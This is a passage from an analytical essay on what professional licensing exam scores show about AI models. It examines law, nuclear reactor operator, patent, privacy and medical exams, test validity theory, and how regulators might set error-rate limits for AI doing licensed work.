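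Three of the eight models reached the passing score of 15, but the paper's text counts only two. It therefore compares a pass rate of 25 percent for the models with 35.7 percent for the students, 15 of whom passed. Including GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 16, raises the models' rate to 37.5 percent, slightly above the students'. With only eight models, each one changes the rate by 12.5 points, so this comparison can't show whether models pass more or less often than students.

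GPT-5.4 Pro passed because two good answers made up for a 2 on the first question. If the rule had required 5 points on every question, only Claude and Gemini would have passed. The real exam is stricter than the study's test in a similar way, because candidates need roughly half the marks in each of four sessions. Each session has ten questions on a different area of law. The study's three questions all came from one session, so even a model that scored 20 was tested on only one of the four areas.

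The choice of examiner may matter as much as the choice of questions. All three examiners independently marked every answer from five of the participants. One answer received a 1, a 7 and an 8. Its conclusion about a company director's authority was right, but it didn't cite the decisive section of the code, and the official grading rules don't cover how to mark such an omission. That gap of six or seven points is larger than the margin by which any of the three models passed. The examiners agreed much more closely on most of the other answers. Still, GPT-5.4 Pro passed by only one point, and a slightly stricter mark on any of its answers could have made it fail.

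Using AI graders wouldn't remove this uncertainty. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models mark the same answers, and on the disputed ones 22 of them gave roughly the same marks as the two generous examiners. None consistently gave marks as low as the third examiner's.

### The reactor operator exam

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate commercial nuclear reactors. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, on the part of the exam that covers general engineering knowledge. They chose a model small enough to run on one workstation because nuclear plants often can't send their data to an outside company.

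The researchers used every paper from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main types of US reactor. Each paper has 50 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 697 after excluding three that the NRC's public copies mark as deleted. The researchers tested eight set-ups, some with the original model and others with versions they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations. In most set-ups, the model also received passages from official engineering handbooks with each question.

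Hwang and colleagues used the regulator's own passing score. They cite NRC licensing standards that require a candidate to score at least 80 percent on the written exam and forbid examiners to round up. The researchers applied this rule to each exam separately, as the NRC would for a person. A 50-question exam therefore requires 40 correct answers, and so does an exam with 49 questions left, because 39 out of 49 is only 79.6 percent.

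| Set-up | Correct over all papers | 95% interval | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 48.2% to 55.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Original model with its better handbook search | 64.6% | 60.9% to 68.0% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.6% | 72.3% to 78.7% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned model with its better handbook search | 79.8% | 76.6% to 82.6% | 8 of 14 |

Passing eight papers out of 14 is about what we would expect from a model right on the borderline. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, it has a 58 percent chance of reaching 40 on a 50-question paper and should pass about eight of these 14. It would need to answer about 87 percent of such questions correctly to have a 95 percent chance of passing any one paper. Hwang and colleagues don't claim that their model passes the exam, and they point out that nobody would call a person who passed eight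 of 14 sittings reliably qualified.

A single paper is even weaker evidence, because the interval around a score on 50 questions extends about 11 percentage points in each direction. One question can also decide the outcome. On one of the 2017 papers, the best set-up got 39 of 49 questions right, or 79.6%, and failed. Rounding that up to 80% would have given it a ninth pass.

Combining exam papers into one percentage can reverse the result. The best set-up scored 80.2 percent on all the questions for pressurized water reactors and 79.3 percent on those for boiling water reactors, which looks like a pass for the first and a fail for the second. But it passed only three of the seven pressurized-water papers and five of the seven boiling-water papers. A 68 on one boiling-water paper pulled that average down. The NRC judges each sitting separately, so the number of papers passed is the figure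 that corresponds to a human result.

The researchers kept the questions with figures, which also affected whether the model reached the 80 percent passing mark. The best set-up answered 82.5 percent of the text-only questions correctly but only 68.4 percent of the 136 with figures. A tester who dropped those questions could have reported an overall score above the passing mark.

The test was harder for the model than for people in one respect, because human candidates could study the public question bank from which the NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper straight. The researchers removed exact matches from the fine-tuning questions, though reworded versions may have stayed in. They couldn't rule out that Google's original training data included the public papers, but a starting score of 52 percent suggests that the model hadn't memorized many answers.

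Even 14 passes wouldn't have been enough for a licence, which also requires a written exam on the candidate's own plant and an operating test. The NRC stopped giving this general paper as a separate exam after the September 2021 sitting.

### When the threshold isn't the exam's own

The result of the reactor study could be judged strictly because the regulator set the passing score. Other studies take their passing score from another source, and applying the official rule instead can turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

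Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, tested 13 models on the legal questions from the European patent pre-examinations of 2012 to 2024. Each question has four statements, which the candidate must mark true or false. OpenAI's o1 did best, marking 82 percent of the statements correctly. The researchers conclude that none of the models could have passed in full, because none averaged above 90 percent, which they describe as the level required of professionals.

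The paper gives no source for the 90 percent. The official pass mark for pre-examinations from 2014 onwards is 70 marks out of 100, according to the European Patent Office's *Decision of the Supervisory Board* (2017). That is not the same as getting 70 percent of the statements right. The European Patent Office's *Notice from the Examination Board for the European qualifying examination* (2023) shows how correct answers convert to marks in each of the 20 questions.

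| Statements right in a question | Marks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 |

The marks earned by a given percentage of correct statements depend on how the mistakes are spread across questions, but each question earns at least twice its number of correct statements, minus three. With 82 percent of statements correct, o1 averaged 3.28 correct statements per question, so it earned an average of at least 2 × 3.28 − 3 = 3.56 marks out of 5, or 71 percent. By the same calculation, the paper's threshold of 90 percent corresponds to at least 84 percent of the marks, so Khera and colleagues required at least 14 more marks out of 100 than the examination board does.

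o1 could still have failed. It answered only the legal questions, which carry half the marks, so its performance on the claims analysis is unknown. Its average was also close to the passing score. With 480 statements, the 95 percent interval around 82 percent runs from about 79 to 85 percent, and getting 79 percent of statements right guarantees only about 66 percent of the marks. On the 2021 exam, o1 got 75 percent of the legal statements right, which could be worth 60 to 72 percent of the marks.

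The best evidence for a whole exam paper comes from another model, GPT-4o. Khera and colleagues gave it complete exam files, including the claims questions, for ten of the years. In its best year, 2013, it got 83 percent right. If that figure covers the whole paper, GPT-4o would have earned at least 72 marks under the scheme above, which is a pass by the rule that applied to exams from 2014 onwards. In most of the other years it scored 71 percent or less, which at best would have put it right at the pass mark. So the official rule supports the more modest conclusion that the models of 2024 might have passed in a good year but couldn't do so reliably.

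Khera and colleagues also had patent professionals review the models' explanations. The reviewers found serious flaws, such as confusing whether an invention is new with whether it is obvious. The European Patent Office instructs candidates to tick "True" or "False" and disregards any notes they add, although the paper describes candidates as explaining their answers in writing. So bad explanations don't lower the exam score, even though they would matter to a client.

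A different problem arises when the exam body doesn't publish the number of correct answers needed to pass. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, tested ten models on practice exams for four certificates from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). They treated 83.3 percent as a "definite pass" for three of the exams and 84.4 percent for the fourth, on managing privacy programmes. Elsewhere they cite a training company's website for the claim that 85 percent is generally thought to guarantee a pass. They also say that the passing score corresponds to roughly 66 to 83 percent.

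The official rule differs from all of these figures. IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook*, for the certificate in AI governance, describes the passing score as a set number of correct answers, which IAPP places at 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. As with other scaled scores, a 300 doesn't show the percentage of correct answers. Only 85 of the exam's 100 questions count, so someone with 83 correct answers could have anywhere from 68 to 83 of those 85 right, or between 80 and 98 percent.

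The strongest results don't depend much on the exact passing score. GPT-5 got 84 of the 90 questions right on the US privacy law exam, or 93.3 percent, with an interval of about 88 to 98 percent. That is above every estimate of the passing score in the paper, so it is good evidence of a pass on the practice exam, as long as the training company's estimate isn't far too low. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the real exam. IAPP's *Why take chances?* says the association's practice exams are the same length as the real ones and cover the same body of knowledge, but they could still differ in difficulty.

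The weaker models are harder to classify as passing or failing. Llama 3 70B scored 81.1 percent on the same exam, below the "definite pass" but within the range where the real passing score may lie. Llama 3 8B scored 66.7 percent on the exam for privacy technologists, and Witherspoon and colleagues write that it barely made the minimum. That minimum, like the 83.3 percent, is unofficial, so it is best to report both models' results as percentages without saying whether they passed.

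## Testing whether the score means the same for a model as for a person

A licensing exam covers only a small part of the job. Step 2 CK consists of multiple-choice questions, while a doctor also has to take a history from a frightened patient, examine them and notice when a diagnosis doesn't fit. Medical boards can still rely on the result because people who know the tested material tend to have the untested skills too. A model with the same score may lack those skills, so any claim that it has them needs separate evidence.

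Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. It depends on the conclusion and on who took the exam. Evidence that a doctor's score of 250 predicts good care therefore doesn't automatically apply to a model with the same score.

### The step from the exam to the job

The testing theorist Michael Kane divides the reasoning behind a score into four steps. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) apply these steps to AI models.

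- Scoring: the marks correctly reflect the answers.
- Generalization: the candidate would do about as well on another set of similar questions.
- Extrapolation: someone who does well on such questions will also do well at the job.
- Decision: the result is good enough to justify a licence, a place or some other outcome.

Checking the answer key, the marking and the margin above the passing score covers the first two steps. People and models are most likely to differ at the extrapolation step. A doctor who knows which drug to give after a heart attack usually learned it in training that also included years around patients. A model can learn the same fact from text alone, so its correct answer doesn't show that it has learned anything else that training teaches.

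Samuel Messick, another testing theorist, identified two main ways this step can fail. A test can capture too little of the skill it is meant to measure, as when a multiple-choice exam never requires the candidate to question a patient. Something unrelated to the skill can also affect the score, as when a model has memorized the exam's questions.

### What exam scores predict about doctors

The best-known evidence that the extrapolation works for people comes from Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*. They studied 60,958 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained abroad and taken Step 2 CK. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, the researchers found that each additional point on the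 exam was associated with 0.2 percent lower mortality. A score one standard deviation higher, about 20 points, was associated with 4 percent lower mortality.

A later study by Norcini and colleagues used scores from the whole series of exams. It covered nearly 200,000 hospitalizations for five common conditions and more than 1,750 doctors, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 5.5 percent lower odds of death. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), using a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They estimated 6 percent lower odds, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 11 percent.

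These are relative reductions. In the data Abulela and colleagues used, 2.7 percent of patients died in hospital, so a doctor who scored one standard deviation above the average would lose about 25 patients in 1,000 instead of 27. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in patients' risk of dying, so no exam could have predicted much of that variation.

Other exams show similar links. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compares newly trained hospital doctors' specialist certification exam scores with the ratings they received at the end of residency. Higher exam scores went with fewer deaths and readmissions among their patients, while the ratings had no such link, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with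 Fewer Deaths* (2024). In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks on two postgraduate medical exams to later professional sanctions. Licensing bodies hope exam scores will reflect untested qualities of this kind.

The evidence is mixed. At one residency programme, Step 2 scores predicted later scores on knowledge tests but were a poor predictor of how residents performed, according to *Do the selection criteria of internal medicine residency program predict resident performance?* Much of the favourable evidence also comes from the organisations behind the exams. Abulela and colleagues worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, and ABIM runs the certification exam. The Sheriff of Sodium criticises the later Norcini study in *Journal Club* (2024), a 44-minute video.

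None of these studies can show that the knowledge itself saved patients, because nobody assigned doctors their scores at random. A licensing board only needs high scorers to be better doctors on average, whatever the reason, but the reason matters much more for a model. If scores predict good care partly because diligent students become careful doctors, a high score is no reason to expect carefulness from a model that got it without diligence.

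### Four Spanish exams and what people find hard

García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether models respond to exam questions as people do. They used Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The exams rank applicants, and 34,553 people applied for 12,366 places. Each question has four options, and a wrong answer loses a third of the points a right one earns.

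The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, along with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They ran each of these six on the exams once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt to answer as an expert, for a total of 12 set-ups. The best set-up, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 of the 839 valid items correctly (94.8 percent). The weakest scored 85.2 percent.

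High accuracy doesn't show whether models tend to miss the same questions as people. For each item, the researchers calculated the share of human candidates who answered it correctly, leaving out those who skipped it, and the share of the 12 set-ups that did. They ranked the items by each share and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means one ranking doesn't help predict the other. They had complete data for 828 items.

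| Exam | Items compared | Average share of people correct | Average share of set-ups correct | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

The models' high scores limit how high the correlation can be, so 0.40 shouldn't be judged against a perfect correlation of 1. All 12 set-ups answered the same 668 of the 828 items correctly. Those items tie for easiest, so the models' results can't reproduce the order in which people found them difficult. The researchers needed to know how low the correlation would be if the models were using the same skill as people and were just much better at it.

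They answered this with a simulation in which models and people share one scale of difficulty and the models have the same advantage on every item. In simplified form, if h is the share of people who answer an item correctly and m is a model's chance of doing so:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = ln(h / (1 − h)) + Δ

The constant Δ is the models' advantage. Suppose it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 12. An item that 20 percent of people get right has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 12 gives 3 to 1, so a model would get it right 75 percent of the time. An item that 60 percent of people get right would rise to 95 percent, and one that 90 percent get right would rise to 99 percent. The model would do better than people on every item, but would still make most of its mistakes on the items people find hardest.

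García-Hidalgo and colleagues chose Δ to match the models' actual average accuracy and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The average correlation was 0.63, and 95 percent of runs fell between 0.59 and 0.66. No run produced a value as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 items that all 12 set-ups but fewer than half of the people would get right, while the actual number was 147.

### What the gap between 0.40 and 0.63 shows

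The gap is good evidence against treating a model as an exceptionally strong human candidate. Models easily answer some questions that most people get wrong, and they do so more often than a general advantage would explain. An examiner can reasonably take a person's correct answer to such a question as a sign of unusually deep knowledge, but a model's correct answer is weaker evidence because the question may not have been hard for it.

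The study can't establish why those questions were easy. Models may be especially good at recalling rare facts, or their training data may have included similar questions. The researchers ruled out picking the longest option as the main cause, because always doing so would have scored 34.6 percent, better than the 25 percent expected from guessing but far below any model. They also found no clear sign that models did better on items where such surface clues pointed to the right answer.

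The gap also doesn't prove that models and people use two separate abilities. The simulation tested only one version of a shared ability, in which the models' advantage is the same on every item. An advantage that varied from item to item could lower the correlation too. The study also had no second human group for comparison. Experienced specialists and new graduates might disagree about which items are hard, and without their results we can't say how unusual a correlation of 0.40 is.

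The models' mistakes looked fairly human. When they answered wrongly, they picked the wrong option most popular with people 63.7 percent of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong options in proportion to their popularity with people, the figure would have been 64.9 percent, too close to distinguish from the actual result. Every set-up got every item right in the tenth that people found easiest, so the worrying pattern from the Angoff example, in which a model misses what nearly every borderline candidate knows, hardly appeared. But the simulation also predicts this, because models that score above 90 percent make few mistakes.

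The choice of set-ups could have affected the 0.40 correlation. All 12 come from just two developers, and different subsets give correlations from 0.31 to 0.40. The testers also withheld the images in nursing and pharmacy, which made some items hard for the models for a reason that didn't apply to people. That can't explain the lowest figure, 0.30 for medicine, where the models did receive the images. The comparison would be less informative with stronger models, because if a model answers every item correctly, its answers don't show which items are harder for it. Yaneva and colleagues had many more errors to work with when they compared ChatGPT's answers with item difficulty in 2023.

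Even a perfect correlation would not have tested the extrapolation step, because a model could do well and badly on the same questions as people and still be bad at questioning a patient. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore make no claim about how the models would perform in a clinic.

### Removing the correct option

Another approach is to remove a question's familiar answer without changing the medical knowledge needed to answer it. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of these questions.

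All six did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 18, 23 and 25 correct answers, though not necessarily in that order, because the paper's text and table differ on which model had which loss.

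Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should score the same on both versions, so the drop suggests that the models tested rely on familiar patterns. Another possible explanation is that the altered questions require more certainty. A model can answer an original question correctly by judging one option slightly better than the rest, but on the altered version it has to be confident enough to reject every specific option, including one that looks nearly right. The experiment shows that these models' scores depended heavily on the right answer being among the options. People might also lose marks without it, but no human group took the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show that a doctor's score would depend on it less.

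This dependence on the answer options still matters because doctors don't get a list of four possible diagnoses with each patient. A model that is good at picking the right diagnosis from a list may be worse at recognizing when none of the listed diagnoses fits.

The six models date from early 2025 or before, and the scores of the two that reasoned at length fell the least, so the size of the drop may differ for current systems. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tests a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on comparable questions from MetaMedQA. This extension of MedQA includes questions where none of the specific options is correct and questions about an organ that doesn't exist.

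### When a person has to use the answer

An exam score measures how a model performs alone on a complete written case. In practice, a doctor or patient decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion about this in their paper's title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

Trials with doctors show how large the loss can be. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, lists three studies that compared doctors alone, doctors with a model, and the model alone. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 on diagnosis in 2024, with 50 doctors and six cases, and on treatment decisions in 2025, with 92 doctors and five cases. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors a version of Google's PaLM 2 adapted for medicine and used 302 difficult published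 cases. The score in McDuff's study is the percentage of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first ten suggestions.

| Task | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| List of possible diagnoses, PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first trial, GPT-4 outscored the doctors by 18 points, but access to it raised their score by only 2. On treatment decisions, doctors gained almost all of the model's 8-point lead, and in the third study they gained half of the model's lead. A hospital therefore can't predict from the model's own score how much its doctors will improve, because that depends on the task and on how people use the system.

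These models are now old, and the doctors had rarely used one, so their habits are out of date too. The newest relevant study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), combines a safety benchmark with a randomized study of doctors working alongside AI.

### Checking the exam against patients' records

Researchers can measure how well exam questions reflect clinical work. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes validating medical benchmarks the way psychologists validate tests for depression or intelligence. It describes three kinds of evidence. Criterion evidence shows whether the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as correct diagnoses of real patients. Content evidence shows whether the questions cover the work. Construct evidence shows whether differences in score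 reflect differences in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

They tried this on MedQA with records from a large academic hospital. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten patients whose doctors had written that answer into their plan. They then checked whether a model that answered the exam question correctly also got the matching real cases right. The last column below isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other figures if every question counts equally.

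| Model | MedQA questions correct | Real cases correct | Real cases correct after a right exam answer | Real cases correct after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

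Llama 3 was 56 percent accurate on the cases matching 54 percent of the questions. Its accuracy across all the matching cases was 48 percent, so its accuracy x on the cases matching the other 46 percent of questions must satisfy 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46 × x = 0.48, which gives x ≈ 0.39.

For four of the seven models, accuracy was more than 25 points higher after a right exam answer than after a wrong one (last two columns), so knowing the tested fact did go with handling the real case. Even so, six of the seven models failed on more than half the cases that matched their correct answers. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer is a weak predictor because the fourth column is only a little higher than the third. That comparison understates the difference, because the third column already includes the cases in the fourth.

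The exam was much worse at ranking the models. Llama 3 ranked sixth on MedQA but first on the real cases, and GPT-4 ranked second on MedQA but sixth on the real cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, which is effectively zero. GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer to the real notes. Excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to about 0.18, but seven models are too few to establish whether MedQA scores predict how models rank on real cases.

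The real cases were harder partly because clinical notes contained many more medical concepts than MedQA's case descriptions, and much of that detail was irrelevant. MedQA also has too many questions about diagnosis relative to treatment. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that two cases can share a correct answer without being clinically similar, so some of the drop may come from imperfect matching.

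In their longer-term proposal, each hospital would test models on public benchmarks and on its own patients' records, compare the results, and publish only a validation score for each benchmark, so the records would stay in the hospital. Researchers could rank benchmarks by those scores, and a hospital choosing a system could rely on a benchmark that had worked at similar hospitals.

Deborah Raji, one of Alaa's co-authors, made a related argument with colleagues in the journal NEJM AI. In *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she told Science News that test designers should start from how people will use the system. They could interview clinicians about their work, collect the questions people ask in pilot projects and have experts try to provoke failures. She also wants hospitals to publish lists of the AI products they use and vendors to disclose how they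 test them. The article cites a review that found only 5 percent of studies of medical language models used real patient data.

The Pennsylvania studies found a small but measurable link between doctors' exam scores and their patients' survival, so Raji goes too far when she says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how even real doctors perform. Her proposals don't depend on that claim, because even if the link were strong for doctors, a model's exam score could still be a poor predictor of how well it does a task such as summarizing notes.

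Using real conversations doesn't fully solve the problem either. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' chats with AI and marks answers against criteria that doctors wrote. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) traces about 89 percent of the benchmark's clinical criteria to official guidelines. A high score therefore shows mainly that a model's advice follows guidelines. It doesn't measure whether patients who receive that advice get better, which is the question Norcini and colleagues asked about doctors.

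### Whether clinical ability has risen with exam scores

A strong argument in defense of exam results is that models have improved on harder clinical tasks as they improved on exams, which we would expect if both draw on the same ability. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on the German licensing exam, and it also scored 51.6 percent to GPT-3.5's 36.6 percent on *AgentClinic*, which turns MedQA questions into simulated consultations. The model has up to 20 exchanges to question the patient and order tests before it gives a diagnosis.

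The 2026 studies listed in the Nature Medicine supplement compare models with doctors on patient cases. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real emergency cases, using text only. It gave the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67.1 percent of them, compared with 55.3 percent for doctors. Ferber and colleagues had models work through past emergency cases in a simulated records system, where they had to request information. The models diagnosed 87.8 percent correctly and the doctors 78.1 percent. Liévin and colleagues had actors play patients over several visits. A Google model's treatment plans for the first visit were appropriate 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for primary care doctors.

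Each comparison favours the model in some way. The doctors in the study with actors had to use an unfamiliar text chat, and Ferber's simulated patients drew their replies from discharge summaries written after the diagnosis was known. But these tasks are much closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam, and the results make it hard to argue that models score well on exams only because of the format.

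The reply is weaker as a defence of the exam score. Two abilities can both improve from one generation of models to the next without one being a good guide to the other. A child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but the tallest child in a class doesn't necessarily know the most words. A licensing board uses an exam to distinguish between people who sit it in the same year. Using it the same way for models would be justified only if higher-scoring models were better at clinical work than lower-scoring models released at about the same time.

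The evidence on that test is mixed. In *AgentClinic*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 62.1 percent, but GPT-4o scored only 34.2 percent, below the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o had correctly answered at least 85 percent of the original MedQA questions in Bedi's sample. Three doctors averaged 54 percent, with a margin of error of 28.5 points, so the study can't show whether Claude outperformed doctors.

Safety is another reason to doubt that a score means the same for a model as for a person. Wu and colleagues first ran NOHARM on 31 models, using 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. The Nature Medicine supplement reports that the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and that safety was only moderately correlated with scores on existing AI and medical knowledge tests. It also warns that a model with near-perfect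 multiple-choice scores may do poorly on SCT-Bench, whose 750 questions test whether a model revises its judgment appropriately when new information conflicts with the old.

A moderate correlation means knowledge scores contain some information about safety, so they can help a hospital rule out a model that knows too little medicine. But they are a poor way to choose between two models that both score above 90 percent, because the difference in their exam scores is small and much of the difference in safety comes from things the exam doesn't measure.

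## Deciding whether an AI system may do licensed work

A health regulator deciding whether an AI system may renew prescriptions on its own needs to estimate how many patients the system will harm. That number depends on how often the system makes mistakes, how serious they are, and how many cases it handles. An exam percentile measures none of these, and it changes with the ability of the people the system is compared with. Before giving permission, the regulator should therefore set a maximum acceptable rate of harm and require the developer to show that the system stays below it.

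### Error rates, volume and shared mistakes

An AI system's rank depends on the people it is compared with. Suppose a system gives harmful advice in 2 percent of cases. It would rank near the bottom in a city where most doctors do so in 1 percent of cases, and near the top in a region where most doctors are overworked and do so in 4 percent. In both places, 20 of every 1,000 patients would get harmful advice from it. Similarly, GPT-4's bar exam percentile was higher when it was compared with February's examinees, who were a weaker group.

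Small error rates add up over many cases. At an error rate of 1 percent, a doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year makes 20 mistakes, while a system that handles a million cases makes 10,000. Volume alone isn't a reason to refuse permission, because doctors who err equally often would make as many mistakes with the same patients. But high volume makes an imprecise estimate of the error rate more harmful. If the true rate is 1.1 percent, the doctor makes two more mistakes a year than estimated and the system makes 1,000 more.

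Copies of one model can also repeat the same error. If doctors who each miss 1 percent of dangerous drug combinations check a million prescriptions that contain one, they miss 10,000. If a second doctor checks every prescription and the two doctors' mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 100. But if a model with the same error rate does the first check and a second copy with the same gaps does the second, the second copy could miss all 10,000 that the first missed. The real figures would probably lie somewhere in between, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and two copies of a model don't always give the same answer. Once somebody finds a shared error, it is easier to correct, because the developer can fix every copy at once.

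The severity of mistakes can matter more than their number. A critical error is an answer that would cause serious harm if someone acted on it.

| | Errors per million cases | Share of errors that are critical | Critical errors per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 99% correct | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| System B, 97% correct | 30,000 | 1% | 300 |

System A would get the higher exam score but make more than three times as many critical errors, so a regulator needs a separate limit on critical errors. The limit should depend on what the system is allowed to do. If a doctor checks each answer and catches nine out of ten critical errors, the system can make ten times as many as an unchecked system with the same number reaching patients.

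### How much a perfect score proves

A model that answers all 280 questions on Step 1 of the US medical exam correctly could still have an error rate well above zero on such questions. A model that makes an average of one mistake in every 500 questions has a 57 percent chance of answering all 280 correctly.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how high the error rate could be after a perfect score. If the true rate is p, the chance of answering n questions in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which that chance is only 5 percent:

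(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system answers all 280 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.1 percent, or nearly 11,000 errors in a million cases. This upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is 3 divided by the number of questions. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

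A system that makes a few errors can still meet the limit, but the tester needs more cases to show it.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The tester should choose the number of cases in advance. Someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough will approve unsafe systems more often than the 95 percent suggests.

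All these figures are valid only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle at work, and exam questions aren't. Exam writers cover a syllabus, supply the facts a candidate needs and make sure that one answer is clearly best. Real patients leave things out, and some have conditions that the exam doesn't cover. If a system always fails with patients who have a condition that affects 1 person in 200, a random sample of 280 patients has a 25 percent chance of including none of them. An exam that leaves out the condition would never reveal the problem, however many questions it had.

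A system's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases it handles. On the US reactor operator exam, the best set-up that Hwang and colleagues tested did much worse on questions with figures, which made up about a fifth of the exam. In a job where half the questions involved a diagram, it would be right about 75 percent of the time instead of 80. A developer who wants to use the 3/n rule should draw cases from the workplace where the system will run, and repeat the test if the system moves to another workplace.

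### Answers that fail a candidate whatever the total

Japan's medical licensing exam has a separate limit for critical errors. About 10 of its 400 questions include a contraindicated option, an answer that is grossly unethical or could lead directly to a patient's death or the permanent loss of an organ's function. A candidate who chooses more than three of these options fails, even with an excellent total score.

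The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025), which announces the results of the February 2025 exam, lists three conditions. A candidate had to meet all of them:

- at least 160 of the 200 points for essential questions, where a clinical question carries three points and a general one carries one
- at least 221 of the 300 points for the remaining questions
- no more than three contraindicated options chosen.

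Someone could therefore answer 396 of the 400 questions correctly and still fail, if all four wrong answers were contraindicated options.

The pass conditions treat ordinary knowledge and dangerous mistakes differently. *Trends in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* describes the grading as partly norm-referenced, and the pass mark for the remaining questions changes from year to year. It was 230 in 2024, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第118回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2024), so a candidate with 225 would have failed that year and passed the next. The overall pass rate barely moved, from 92.4 to 92.3 percent. The mark for essential questions and the limit on contraindicated options were the same in both years, which makes sense because the danger of an answer doesn't depend on how other candidates perform.

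Recent models comfortably pass the parts of the exam that depend on points. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 793 usable questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams. The models answered 95.6 to 97.2 percent correctly, and all four exceeded the passing marks in both years. On the essential questions, each lost fewer than 10 points.

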